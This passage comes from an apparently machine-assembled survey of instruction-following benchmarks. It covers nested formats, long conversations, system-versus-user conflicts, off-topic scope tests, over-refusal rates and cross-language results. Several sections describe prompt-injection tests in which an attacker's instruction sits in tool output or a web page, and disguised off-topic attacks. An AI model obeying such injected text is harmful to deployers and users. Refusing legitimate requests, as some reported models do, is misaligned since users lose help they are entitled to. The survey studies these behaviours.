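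*IFHierBench* (Mao and Chen, 2026) uses checkers that locate the relevant part of the response before checking it. Its 600 prompts have up to three levels of nesting, with 150 prompts at each depth. Such a test seems needed, since 68% of 606 prompt templates that specified an output format, all taken from open-source applications, contained at least one nested requirement.

| Prompt-level pass rate | No nesting | 1 level | 2 levels | 3 levels |
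|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.7% | 49.3% | 43.3% | 35.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.7% | 42.0% | 28.0% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.7% | 38.0% | 14.0% | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.0% | 5.3% | 2.0% | 2.7% |

Scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 drop most at the first level of nesting, partly because of how responses are scored. If a checker can't find a section, everything that belongs inside it counts as failed, so a single error in the outer JSON can make a response fail all its constraints. GPT-5.5's constraint-level rate fell from 95% to 60% with the first level but was 67% at the third. Since individual constraints did not become harder after the first level, the further decline in its prompt-level rate may reflect larger sets of constraints rather than depth. A test with the same number of constraints at every depth would separate the two effects.

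Comparing the two rates also helps show how a model fails. At three levels, Gemini 3 Flash passed more whole prompts than DeepSeek-R1 but met only 8% of individual constraints, while DeepSeek-R1 met 31%. Mao and Chen explain that Gemini tended to get the outer structure wrong, so everything inside it failed too, while DeepSeek-R1 more often got the structure right but missed scattered details. Correcting the format might therefore fix many of Gemini's failures at once but would help DeepSeek-R1 less.

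### Long conversations

In a long conversation, a model may also lose track of an instruction given many turns earlier. MultiChallenge (Deshpande, Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of failure and, according to *ComplexIF*, uses a separate rubric to grade each conversation.

*One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced EvolIF, a benchmark in which a simulated user keeps changing topics and constraints, and the conversation ends when repeated failures exhaust the user's patience. GPT-5 had the highest stability score, 66.4%, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro by 5.59%. Jia and colleagues found that models were poor at recovering from a failure and that the differences between models became clearer as conversations went on. This design is closer to a real user's experience, but it makes late turns hard to compare because weak models reach them only in conversations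 that went well.

SEQUOR (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) tests models in conversations of exactly 50 turns, with constraints taken from real chats. According to the summary in *Instruction Capacity*, accuracy fell between the first and last turns by more than 11% with a single constraint, by more than 38% with several at once, and by more than 40% when the user introduced them one after another. Replacing a constraint mid-conversation restored accuracy to its initial level, but accuracy then fell faster. The judge model wrongly rejected 11.5% of correct answers, which is about the size of the decline for a single constraint. These errors would create a decline only if they became more frequent as the conversation grew longer.

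*ComplexIF*, by contrast, found no effect of conversation length between four and ten user turns. Models met constraints from the opening message as often as those stated just before the final response. The estimated effect was a rise of 0.53 points per turn (standard error 0.46), which is compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 9 between the shortest and longest conversations.

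The simplest explanation for the different results is that SEQUOR tests longer conversations than *ComplexIF*. If SEQUOR's 11% decline for one constraint were spread evenly over the conversation, it would amount to little more than 1% over six turns, too little for *ComplexIF* to detect. The larger declines with several constraints would be easier to detect over six turns, so conversation length alone may not explain the difference.

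Two features of *ComplexIF* could also hide an effect. First, its filter kept a conversation only if a strong model could still meet every constraint at the end. If longer conversations are harder, the filter would remove more of them and leave the easier ones. Second, GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the earlier replies, not the models under test. In a published example, those replies follow the user's rules, so a model could comply by imitating them. In ordinary use, a model continues from its own replies, including its mistakes.

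The steepest decline in SEQUOR occurs when a user keeps adding constraints. Later turns then have both a longer history and more constraints to meet, so some of the decline would occur even if the model forgot nothing.

A tester can separate the effect of forgetting constraints from the effect of having many to follow by repeating them all at the end of the conversation. The number of constraints and the history stay the same, but the model no longer has to find the constraints in earlier messages. MMMT-IF, a 2024 benchmark with conversations of up to 20 turns about images, included this comparison. *Instruction Capacity* reports that repeating the constraints raised the share that models met by 22.3 points on average. Much of those models' difficulty was in finding instructions scattered through the conversation. A deployer can reduce this difficulty by restating the important ones.

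## Testing instructions that conflict with other instructions or with training habits

A model that follows an instruction when it is given alone may break it when another instruction, or a habit from training, favours a different response. Suppose a system prompt tells a cooking assistant to answer only in English, and a user asks for a recipe written in French. Most models can write the recipe in either language, so the test measures which instruction the model follows, not whether it can follow them. The tester has to decide beforehand which instruction should take priority.

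### The order of priority that developers intend

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the usual order of priority in 2024. The system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then the earlier conversation, and last the output of tools, such as web pages and documents. This order lets deployers control their products. It also protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document for the model to obey.

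*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models follow this order, using 3,538 examples across nine tasks. In one task, the system prompt tells the model to extract the verbs from the user's message, and the message asks for a translation into Spanish. The correct response is a list of verbs, including those in the request to translate.

Each task has three settings. The reference setting puts compatible instructions in a single user message. The aligned setting spreads the same instructions across the system prompt, the user's message and any tool output. The conflict setting adds an incompatible instruction at a lower level. The table gives average scores across the nine tasks for six models from 2024.

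| Model | Reference | Aligned | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.9 | 91.0 | 70.0 |
| Qwen2 72B | 87.6 | 85.7 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.6 | 84.2 | 44.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 85.9 | 85.1 | 30.7 |
| Mistral Large | 87.5 | 86.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 92.3 | 78.8 | 14.0 |

Llama-3.1-70B had the highest reference score and the lowest conflict score, so being good at the tasks doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the order of priority. Zhang and colleagues think GPT-4o did best because OpenAI had trained it on instruction priority. But GPT-4o's score fell from 94.0 in the reference setting to 62.5 when a tool's output contained an attacker's instruction.

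In most errors, the model followed the lower-priority instruction and ignored the higher-priority one. Models were also more likely to follow an instruction with stricter wording, whatever its priority. Stating the order of priority at the top of the system prompt helped little. It raised Llama-3.1-70B's average from 14.0 to 17.1 but lowered GPT-4o's tool-use score from 63.2 to 56.0.

### Two demands that cannot both be met

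Geng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Control Illusion*, used a simpler design. They took 100 writing tasks and six pairs of contradictory constraints that a program can check, such as "at least 10 sentences" and "less than 5 sentences". They put one constraint in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, along with the task. They also ran every pair with the constraints swapped, because models favour some constraints regardless of where they appear. All six models tested favoured lower case over capitals, for instance, so they would seem to follow the system prompt whenever it asked for lower case.

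The main score is the share of responses that meet only the system prompt's constraint. A second score, the priority adherence ratio, leaves out responses that meet neither constraint:

$$\text{PAR} = \frac{R_1}{R_1 + R_2}$$

Here $R_1$ is the share of responses that meet only the system prompt's constraint, and $R_2$ is the share that meet only the user's. If 30 of 100 responses follow the system prompt, 50 follow the user and 20 follow neither, $R_1$ is 30% and the ratio is 30/(30 + 50), or 37.5%.

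The table gives results for short prompts. In the last column, the system prompt also tells the model that it must always follow the constraint.

| Model | One constraint alone | System prompt's constraint in a conflict | With emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
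| Qwen 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |

The models followed the system prompt in 9.6% to 45.8% of conflicts, averaged over all versions of the prompts. Geng and colleagues concluded that separating system and user messages does not establish a reliable order of priority.

A model that ignored the roles would follow each side about equally often, in roughly 40% to 45% of responses. Without emphasis, the two GPT models scored close to that level and the other four scored far below it, so those four favoured the user.

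The same baseline also matters for the study's finding that models respond more to social authority than to message roles. When the user's message contained both constraints, one attributed to a CEO and the other to an intern, Qwen 7B's priority adherence ratio was 54.0%, compared with 14.4% when the system message conflicted with the user's. But a model that ignored the job titles would get 50%. The evidence that models respond to expert consensus is stronger. For each of the three models tested, 62% to 78% of the responses that met exactly one constraint met the one that most experts supposedly endorsed.

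### Separating role from position

The user's message normally comes after the system prompt, so a model that obeys the user may just be following the latest instruction. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, controlled for this with 41 pairs of contradictory constraints. They first checked that each model could follow the constraints without a conflict. Then they ran the conflict between system and user, and finally put both instructions into the user's message and counted how often the model followed the first one. Their measure of the system prompt's authority is

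$$\text{authority} = P(\text{follows system prompt}) - P(\text{follows first instruction in the user's message})$$

All eight models followed at least 94% of the constraints when there was no conflict. In conflicts, their rates of following the system prompt ranged from 10% to 96%. Differences in their ability to follow the constraints can't explain that spread, because their scores without a conflict hardly differ.

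The authority measure was +45 points for Gemma-4-31B and about +20 for gpt-oss-20b and Gemma-4-E4B. For two Llama models it was −29 and −26, and for Qwen2.5-7B it was −15. Moving an instruction from the user's message into the system prompt made these three models less likely to follow it, which position alone can't explain. Gemma-3-27B serves as a check on the method because its chat template has no separate system role and adds the system prompt to the user's message. Its score was +2.

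### System prompts over several turns

*SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on more realistic system prompts. Annotators adapted its 500 system prompts from real logs, and each comes with a five-turn conversation. About a fifth of the user's requests conflict with the system prompt. A judge model checks each response against a human-written checklist, so the judge doesn't have to work out which instruction has priority.

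Conflicts lowered scores much less than in IHEval. GPT-4o met every relevant constraint in 77.8% of turns without a conflict and 71.4% with one. For Llama-3.1-70B the figures were 60.7% and 59.0%, although its IHEval score fell from 78.8 to 14.0. One likely reason is that IHEval's conflicts were chosen because they confused models in trials. How well a model follows its system prompt therefore depends a great deal on the kind of conflict, and its score on one benchmark is a poor predictor of its score on another.

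SysBench also reports how many conversations are still free of errors after each turn. In conversations where later turns depend on earlier ones, GPT-4o's figure fell from 84.8% after the first turn to 33.7% after the fifth. This looks like a model that gradually forgets its instructions, but the measure can only fall, since one mistake rules out a conversation for good. Of the conversations that were still free of errors, GPT-4o got the next turn right 81%, 78%, 82% and 78% of the time. These rates are about constant, so compounding explains most of the fall after the first turn. (The surviving conversations may be easier than average, which could hide some real decline.)

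### Results from 2026

Newer tests suggest that some models now handle most conflicts correctly. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, July 2026), from the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. Overall compliance ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. The average was 84.6% when the user contradicted the system prompt and 69.6% when a tool's output contradicted the user. Models that did well on one kind of conflict did not always do well on the other.

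The type of requirement also mattered. Several models resisted injected instructions to take unauthorised actions more reliably than those to change the language or facts of their response, a difference that a single security score would hide. For example, an assistant might refuse a web page's instruction to make a purchase but follow one to reply in another language.

### Instructions that go against training

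An instruction can conflict with a model's training even when it is consistent with the rest of the prompt. Developers train models on responses that are correct, tidy and helpful, so an instruction to write something wrong or untidy goes against that training.

*Inverse IFEval* (Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues, 2025) identifies the usual standards in training data and reverses them. The benchmark has 1,012 prompts of eight types, half in English and half in Chinese. Judge models score the responses, and they were 98% accurate on a set that experts labelled. The table gives English scores for OpenAI's o3 at high effort and for two versions of Qwen3-235B, one trained to reason before answering and one not.

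| Type | Example | o3 | Qwen3, reasoning | Qwen3, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question correction | A multiple-choice question with no correct option | 56.7 | 5.9 | 34.8 |
| Intentional flaws | Put one typo in the first sentence and two in the second | 88.4 | 56.6 | 35.7 |
| Code without comments | Write a database command with no comments | 82.9 | 79.7 | 85.4 |
| Unusual formatting | Give ten pieces of advice with no list or paragraphs | 68.4 | 57.9 | 21.7 |
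| Deliberate errors | Answer ten easy questions, but only five correctly | 78.9 | 58.4 | 21.9 |
| Misleading resemblance | Two people run a 400-metre path at different speeds; how far does each run? | 70.6 | 40.3 | 46.8 |
| Changed instructions | Withdraw several questions, then ask a final one | 84.6 | 64.8 | 59.3 |
| Counterfactual answers | Answer from a text that names the wrong author | 82.1 | 68.5 | 51.9 |
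| Overall | | 75.7 | 54.2 | 40.3 |

Models ranked differently on *Inverse IFEval* than on ordinary tests. Among 15 models, Qwen3-235B without reasoning came fifth on IFEval and last on *Inverse IFEval*. It can follow formatting rules, but it often didn't when the rules required an unusual format.

The overall score mixes several abilities, though. The runners' problem mainly tests careful reading. Question correction rewards the model for not doing what the prompt seems to ask, and the reasoning version of Qwen3 did much worse on this type than the non-reasoning version. In one such failure, Claude 4 Opus worked out that none of the four options was right and then chose one anyway.

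When *Inverse IFEval* gave five models 32 attempts at each prompt and kept the best, four of them scored close to 90 or higher. These four could therefore produce the right response, but their scores are weak evidence that they would do so reliably. A model that succeeds in only 10% of attempts has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in 32.

### Staying within an assigned scope

Deployers often want a model to turn down harmless questions unrelated to their product, which conflicts with its training to be helpful. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) tests this with system prompts for 21 assistants that each have a narrow purpose, such as booking medical appointments. Each prompt lists what the assistant may and may not do and includes a refusal message for other questions.

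The test has questions within the assistant's scope, plainly unrelated questions, and unrelated questions in disguise. A plain question might ask for 8 and 2/4 as an improper fraction. The disguised version asks the assistant to classify "Ms. Johnson's mixed-number transaction" for a compliance audit. The final score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate $A$ for legitimate questions and the refusal rate $R$, averaged over plain and disguised questions:

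$$\text{score} = \frac{2AR}{A + R}$$

A model that accepts everything or refuses everything scores zero.

| Model | Accepts legitimate questions | Refuses plain off-topic questions | Refuses disguised ones | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.9 |
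| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |

The claim in the paper's title that models enter the wrong chat "almost always" fits many of the open models but not the best closed ones. But Lei and colleagues found another attack that worked on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, so high scores on this test don't guarantee that a model will stay in scope.

After each question, the researchers added a sentence telling the model to forget the text above, focus on the system prompt and respond appropriately. This raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.9 to 95.0, and the model still accepted 98% of legitimate questions. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the same sentence reduced the share of legitimate questions it accepted from 97% to 57% and also lowered its overall score.

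### Turning up the system prompt

A reminder is still ordinary prompting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, instead changed how the model chooses its words. At each step, a language model gives every possible next piece of text a score, or logit, and turns these scores into probabilities. The method computes the logits twice, once with the deployer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". It then exaggerates the difference:

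$$z = z_{\text{custom}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{custom}} - z_{\text{default}})$$

The researchers call $\alpha$ the system prompt strength. At $\alpha = 0$ the model behaves as usual.

Suppose the system prompt says to answer as a six-year-old, and the user asks for the melting point of iron. With this prompt, "1,538" has a logit of 5 and "really" (as in "really hot") has a logit of 4, so the model will probably give the number. With the default prompt, the logits are 7 and 1. The system prompt moves the model towards a childlike answer, but not far enough to change the most likely word. At $\alpha = 1$, "1,538" gets $5 + (5 - 7) = 3$ and "really" gets $4 + (4 - 1) = 7$, so "really" becomes more likely than "1,538".

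On IFEval, with the constraints in the system prompt, an amplification strength of 1 raised Llama-3.1-8B's strict score from 71.8% to 80.3%. The other four models gained only 1 to 2.5 points, and at a strength of 2 all four did worse than with no amplification. Gains were larger where the instruction conflicted with training. When the system prompt told Qwen2.5-14B to solve maths problems like a weak student, it still got 91% right without amplification. At a strength of 2 it got 11% right, but its accuracy when told to answer like a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%.

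On OffTopicEval, Llama-3.1-8B refused 61% of plain off-topic questions at a strength of 1, up from 18%. But acceptance of legitimate questions fell for all five models, and for Llama from 99% to 73%, although Dong, Hu and colleagues describe it as stable. Much of the gain may therefore come from a general tendency to refuse. A variant avoids most of this problem by replacing the default prompt with one that describes an overly helpful assistant. With this variant at a strength of 3, Llama refused 63% of plain off-topic questions and still accepted 96% of legitimate ones, but it refused only 5% of disguised off-topic questions.

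That variant is the best evidence here that ordinary prompting leaves some ability unused. With no change to its weights, the model could tell many off-topic questions from legitimate ones, though it had previously answered both the same way. However, the method needs access to the logits and about twice the computation.

### Lost ability or changed default

The same distinction matters when a new model stops doing something its predecessor did. The new model may have lost the ability, or it may still do it when asked.

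In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (May 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues scored 49 models on emotional-support conversations. One of their nine measures was advice restraint, which means not rushing to give advice to someone who wants to be heard. On a scale from 1 to 10, this score fell by 2.44 points from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. The average over all nine measures fell by only 0.32, so it barely reflected this drop.

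The researchers then added an instruction to reflect and validate the user's feelings, and to give advice only if asked. GPT-5's score rose by 3.46 points to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's score without the instruction, so GPT-5 could still respond this way but no longer did so by default. GPT-4.1 already held back advice by default, so its score rose by only 0.75 points, which was not clearly different from zero.

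The size of the recovery is uncertain. With two judges from other developers, it measured 1.67 and 1.50 points, about half as much, though still a clear rise in both cases. Of 26 steps from one model generation to the next, this was the only one where restraint fell by more than a point, so the drop was not a general trend among newer models. GPT-5.4 regained 1.71 points without any instruction.

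To tell whether a new model has lost an ability or only changed its default behaviour, a tester can run the old and new models with and without a direct instruction. If the new model does worse only without the instruction, its default has changed, and a deployer can probably fix the problem by asking for the behaviour. If it does worse in both conditions, it may have lost the ability, or the instruction may be too weak. Balp-Straffon and colleagues found that adding a fixed vector to Llama-3.1-8B's internal activations raised its obedience to the system prompt from 13% to 53% on four conflicts. This suggests that a model can fail to follow an instruction under ordinary prompting even when it has the ability to follow it.

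### When a refusal is the right answer

In many of these tests, the correct response is to disobey someone. Suppose the system prompt says "answer only cooking questions, in English". The correct outcome then depends on what the user asks:

| User's request | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| A soup recipe | The recipe in English | A refusal |
| A soup recipe in French | The recipe in English, with or without a note about the language | The recipe in French or in both languages, or a refusal |
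| Help with income tax | A refusal in English | Any help with the tax |
| Which of four soups has no salt, when all four do | Pointing out that none fits | Picking one |

A refusal is justified only if no response could do what the user wants without breaking a higher-priority instruction. The French request doesn't justify a refusal, because the model can still provide the recipe. The tester should decide which cases justify refusal before running the test, and record refusals separately from both obedience and failed attempts.

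Benchmarks differ in how they score responses that acknowledge the conflict, and this affects the results. IHEval's loose check allows an opening line such as "I'm sorry, but I can only extract verbs", but counts a request for clarification as a failure because asking treats both instructions as equal. *Control Illusion* removes any remark about the conflict and checks the rest of the response. GPT-4o made such a remark in 12% of its responses. Of these, 48% followed the system prompt, under 1% followed the user and 51% met neither constraint. The main score counts that 51% as failures, but the priority adherence ratio excludes them, which makes GPT-4o appear to favor the system prompt much more strongly in these cases.

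At the strictest level of *IH-Benchmark*, the system prompt also prescribes the wording of a refusal, and a response passes only if it uses that wording. A model that protects the forbidden information but declines in its own words fails. This is fair if the deployer needs the exact wording, but scoring protection and wording separately would show which one the model got wrong.

Wen and colleagues found that judge models are biased towards obeying the user. If a judge model decides whether a refusal was justified, its prompt has to counter this bias by stating which instruction has priority.

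Every test that rewards refusals should also include legitimate requests, count refusals of them as failures, and report both rates. On OffTopicEval, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o mini have similar overall scores, 79.9 and 77.1. But Flash-Lite answered most of the disguised off-topic questions, while GPT-4o mini refused a third of the legitimate ones, so a deployer would need to make Flash-Lite refuse more often and GPT-4o mini less often.

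## How models compare by size, family and generation

Models are easiest to compare when one tester has run them all with the same settings. For current models, the best source of this kind is *IFBench Benchmark*, where the independent testing company Artificial Analysis publishes its own IFBench runs. As of late 2026, xAI's Grok 4.3 at medium reasoning effort has the top score, 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9% each.

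According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, each score is a prompt-level pass rate under the loose check, averaged over five runs of 294 single-turn prompts. The temperature is 0 for non-reasoning models and usually 0.6 for reasoning models. First and second place differ by 0.4 points, or about one prompt, so the three leaders are effectively tied.

None of the newest flagship models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro) is among the leaders. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new releases, so any of these it has tested must have scored 82.9% or less.

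Scores depend heavily on who made the model. Ai2 published these results from Artificial Analysis in May 2026:

| Developer | Models | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4.20, Grok 4.3 | 82.9%, 81.3% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3.1 Pro | 78.0%, 77.2%, 77.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | 75.9%, 73.9% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 54.3% to 58.6% |

### Which tests still separate the best models

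In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed IFBench from its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score for general ability. It said IFBench was saturated, meaning the benchmark no longer distinguished leading models well enough. None of the nine tests in the current index is dedicated to instruction following.

Only five weeks earlier, Ai2 had written that IFBench had not saturated. There is some evidence for both views. The top score has barely moved since May, and the leading models from xAI, Google and OpenAI were within nine points of one another. But Anthropic's models were at least 15 points behind all of them, a large gap for a saturated test.

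It's also unclear how much higher scores can go. The best model still fails about 50 of the 294 prompts. If some of these failures come from faulty checkers, the highest achievable score is below 100%, and the best models may already be close to it. Someone would have to read the failed responses to find out.

IFEval scores are much closer to the maximum. The 64 models listed on LLM Stats average about 80%, and the highest score is 95.0%, for Qwen3.5-27B. LLM Reference, another site that collects scores, lists 151 models ranging from 6.2% to 96.8%, though it doesn't record who ran the test for the top entry. IFEval is still useful for separating weak models from strong ones, but nearly useless for choosing between strong ones.

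The table lists these scores beside the best results on other tests, including Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to three-turn conversations in eight languages. The highest-scoring of the 20 models in LLM Stats' *Multi-IF* is a July 2025 version of Qwen3-235B, so newer models may well do better.

| Test | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 95.0% | Qwen3.5-27B |
| AdvancedIF | 85.0% | MAI-Thinking-1 |
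| IFBench | 83.3% | Grok 4.3 |
| Multi-IF | 80.6% | Qwen3-235B (reasoning) |
| *ComplexIF*, checkable tasks | 48.4% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| *IFHierBench*, three levels of nesting | 35.3% | GPT-5.5 |
| Eliav's essay test, 80 rules | 1.9% | Gemini 3.5 Flash |

A test can also be too hard to separate models, as Eliav's is with 80 rules. *ComplexIF* and *IFHierBench* currently leave the most room to show differences between strong models.

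### Newer models at the same size

GPT-4 scored 76.9% on IFEval in 2023, and models with about 2 billion parameters had passed that score by 2025. LFM3-1.7B, with 1.7 billion parameters, now ranks second among the 151 models on LLM Reference, based on its developer's own model card.

The same thing is happening on IFBench with larger models. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% in 2025, whereas LLM Stats' *IFBench* lists Qwen3.5-27B at 76.5%. Some of this progress may come from training on the types of constraint in the test. But *ComplexIF*'s checkable tasks put constraints from the same list into new conversations, and Qwen3.5 27B still passed nearly twice as many of them as Qwen3 32B, a slightly larger model from the previous generation.

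A newer generation of models can follow instructions less well than the one before it. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (2025) asked models medical questions and counted how often the answer field exactly matched one of the permitted answers. Llama 3.3 70B gave a permitted answer every time, while the newer Llama 4 Maverick and Scout did so less than 60% of the time. Two families of medical models, OpenBioLLM and HuatuoGPT-o1, were also below 60%, even in their 70-billion-parameter versions, and the small OpenBioLLM never gave a permitted answer.

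The test used a single format, and a correct answer followed by a few extra words would have failed. But software that reads such a field would reject that answer too, so a hospital that replaced Llama 3.3 with Llama 4 in that setup would have lost more than 40% of its answers.

### Larger models of the same family

Size makes little difference to IFBench scores within a current family. Flash-Lite, the lightest of Google's three models in the May results, matched Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's models were all within about four points of each other.

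LLM Stats also lists Qwen3.5-397B-A17B at 76.5%, the same score as the 27-billion-parameter version. The tie is less striking given that the larger model uses only 17 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), as "A17B" in its name indicates. It stores more parameters than the smaller model but doesn't do more computation per token.

*The Instruction Gap* (2026) found a similar pattern in a more practical task, answering questions from company documents. The 13 models it tested each violated instructions between 660 and 1,330 times. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in its family, had 848 violations. Turning on reasoning reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's violations only from 1,202 to 1,094.

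Larger models regain their advantage on harder tests. In *ComplexIF*, Qwen3.5 27B scored almost 10 points higher than the 9B version with reasoning on for both. This may be because developers can train a small model to meet short, precise constraints, but larger models are still better at keeping track of several constraints over a conversation. The families also differ in many ways besides size, so this is only a guess.

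### The same instructions in six languages

All the scores so far, apart from Multi-IF's, are for English. In *XIFBench*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on the same instructions in English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. They started with 93 requests and added up to five constraints to each, which gave 558 instructions. They left out constraints that depend on the language, such as capital letters, and used Google Translate to translate the instructions into the other five languages. GPT-4o judged responses in all six languages against the same English yes-or-no criteria.

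The table gives prompt-level pass rates for eight of the models. The average covers all six languages.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Swahili | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.1% | 76.7% | 71.7% | 69.2% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 73.3% | 73.8% | 65.6% | 72.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.1% | 53.0% | 43.5% | 40.1% | 51.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70.9% | 48.9% | 42.7% | 34.8% | 49.3% |
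| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.9% | 42.8% | 27.2% | 9.7% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.7% | 63.3% | 51.3% | 10.4% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.7% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 5.0% | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59.9% | 57.3% | 21.1% | 1.1% | 38.8% |

In English, the largest Qwen2.5 model scored only 8 points higher than the smallest, which is about a tenth its size. In Hindi the gap was 30 points. Llama's gap was 12 points in English and 25 in Swahili. A good part of the larger models' advantage probably came from knowing the less common languages better rather than from following instructions better.

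Qwen2.5-7B met 88% of individual criteria in English but 10% in Swahili. A score this low probably reflects trouble understanding the request or writing in Swahili rather than poor instruction following.

A model's developer can matter more than its size. In Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B beat Llama-3.1-70B, which is ten times as large, by 8 points. Qwen's developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company and probably trained it on more Chinese text.

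Llama-3.1-70B met 91.7% of criteria in English and passed 70.9% of instructions, which have 4.66 criteria on average. If it met each criterion independently, it would pass $0.917^{4.66}$, or 67%, of instructions. So the gap between constraint-level and prompt-level rates doesn't show that models can follow individual constraints but struggle with whole instructions, as Li and colleagues conclude from it.

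The language gaps may be imprecise because GPT-4o both wrote the constraints and judged the responses, and it may judge Swahili less well than English. Translation quality can also affect scores. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025), which tested more than 20 models in 30 languages, found that accuracy was 7 to 22% lower on machine-translated prompts than on prompts adapted to each language. Even so, it found that models with at least 70 billion parameters were 45 to 60% more accurate than 8-billion-parameter ones, slightly more than the 42% relative difference between the two Llama models' averages in *XIFBench*.

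How well instruction following carries over to other languages depends on the kind of constraint. In *IndicIFEval* (2026), which covers 14 Indian languages with about 800 examples each, models handled formatting constraints well but had trouble with constraints on words. This makes sense, because a bulleted list looks the same in Tamil as in English, while using a required word correctly takes some knowledge of Tamil.

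### Open and closed models

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have caught up with closed models on the two best-known tests. The open model MiniMax-M3 ties with the best closed models on IFBench, and Qwen3.5-27B, also open, leads IFEval on LLM Stats.

In *XIFBench*, the gap between open and closed models depended mostly on the language. Llama-3.1-70B scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in English, but the best open model in Swahili scored 34 points below Gemini 2.0 Flash. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the gap may have narrowed since.

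### A test of 256 models

*When Models Can't Follow* (Young, Gillins and Matthews, October 2025) compares more models than any other study. Of the 331 models then available through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, it tested the 256 that could name the capital of France. It gave each model 20 prompts at a temperature of zero and compared each response with an expected output.

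The models passed 43.7% of the 5,120 tests. One model, a reasoning version of Qwen-Plus, passed all 20 prompts, while ten models passed none. Young and colleagues sorted the prompts into five categories. Models passed 66.9% of the constraint-compliance prompts, 57.8% of the format-conversion prompts, about 45% of both the data-processing and the mathematical prompts, and only 12.0% of the prompts that involve manipulating strings of letters.

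The hardest prompt, with a pass rate of 2.7%, requires the model to remove the vowels and spaces from a garbled phrase, reverse the result, add a hyphen after every third character and put it in lower case. The next hardest (5.5%) requires removing words with repeated letters from a list and returning the rest as JSON. Reversing the first five letters of "Richard" and adding some punctuation had a pass rate of 7.8%. Models process text in pieces that usually span several letters, so manipulating individual letters is harder for them than it looks.

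At least ten of the 20 prompts used by Young and colleagues only ask the model to copy something. "Prime After 10000" reads "Output exactly: '10007'", so the model doesn't have to find a prime. Young and colleagues found it counterintuitive that this prompt (66.4%) was easier than reversing a few letters. The "Base64 Encoding" prompt likewise supplies the encoded text, and the "Safety Refusal" prompt supplies the refusal. The category rates therefore mostly compare copying with tasks that require more than copying, and they are poor evidence about which types of constraint are hard.

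The pass rates also look too low for the difficulty of the prompts. Only 12.5% of models passed a test involving a sum of six single-digit numbers. Some probably showed their working when they were supposed to give only the integer. Others may have run out of time, because the limit was 10 seconds per response, compared with 30 seconds for the question about France. That limit penalises slow models and slow servers. The paper is also inconsistent in places, giving the pass rate for the JSON prompt as both 5.5% and 14.8%.

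With 20 prompts, a model that passes 15 has a 95% interval from 53% to 89%. That range covers both scores for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which got 85% through a free service and 75% through a paid one.

Averages over a developer's models are less noisy, but they combine models of different ages and sizes. Among the larger developers, xAI had the highest average, at 79.3% over seven models, followed by Anthropic (56.8%), Google (52.1%), OpenAI (48.3%) and Qwen (48.1%). xAI also led on IFBench, but Anthropic was well behind Google and OpenAI on that benchmark, whereas it was ahead of both here.

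### One ability or several?

If instruction following were simply a by-product of general ability, the models with the highest general scores should also lead on IFBench. Among recent leading models they don't. The table compares IFBench with version 4.1 of the Intelligence Index, the first version without IFBench in it:

| Model | Intelligence Index, June 2026 | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
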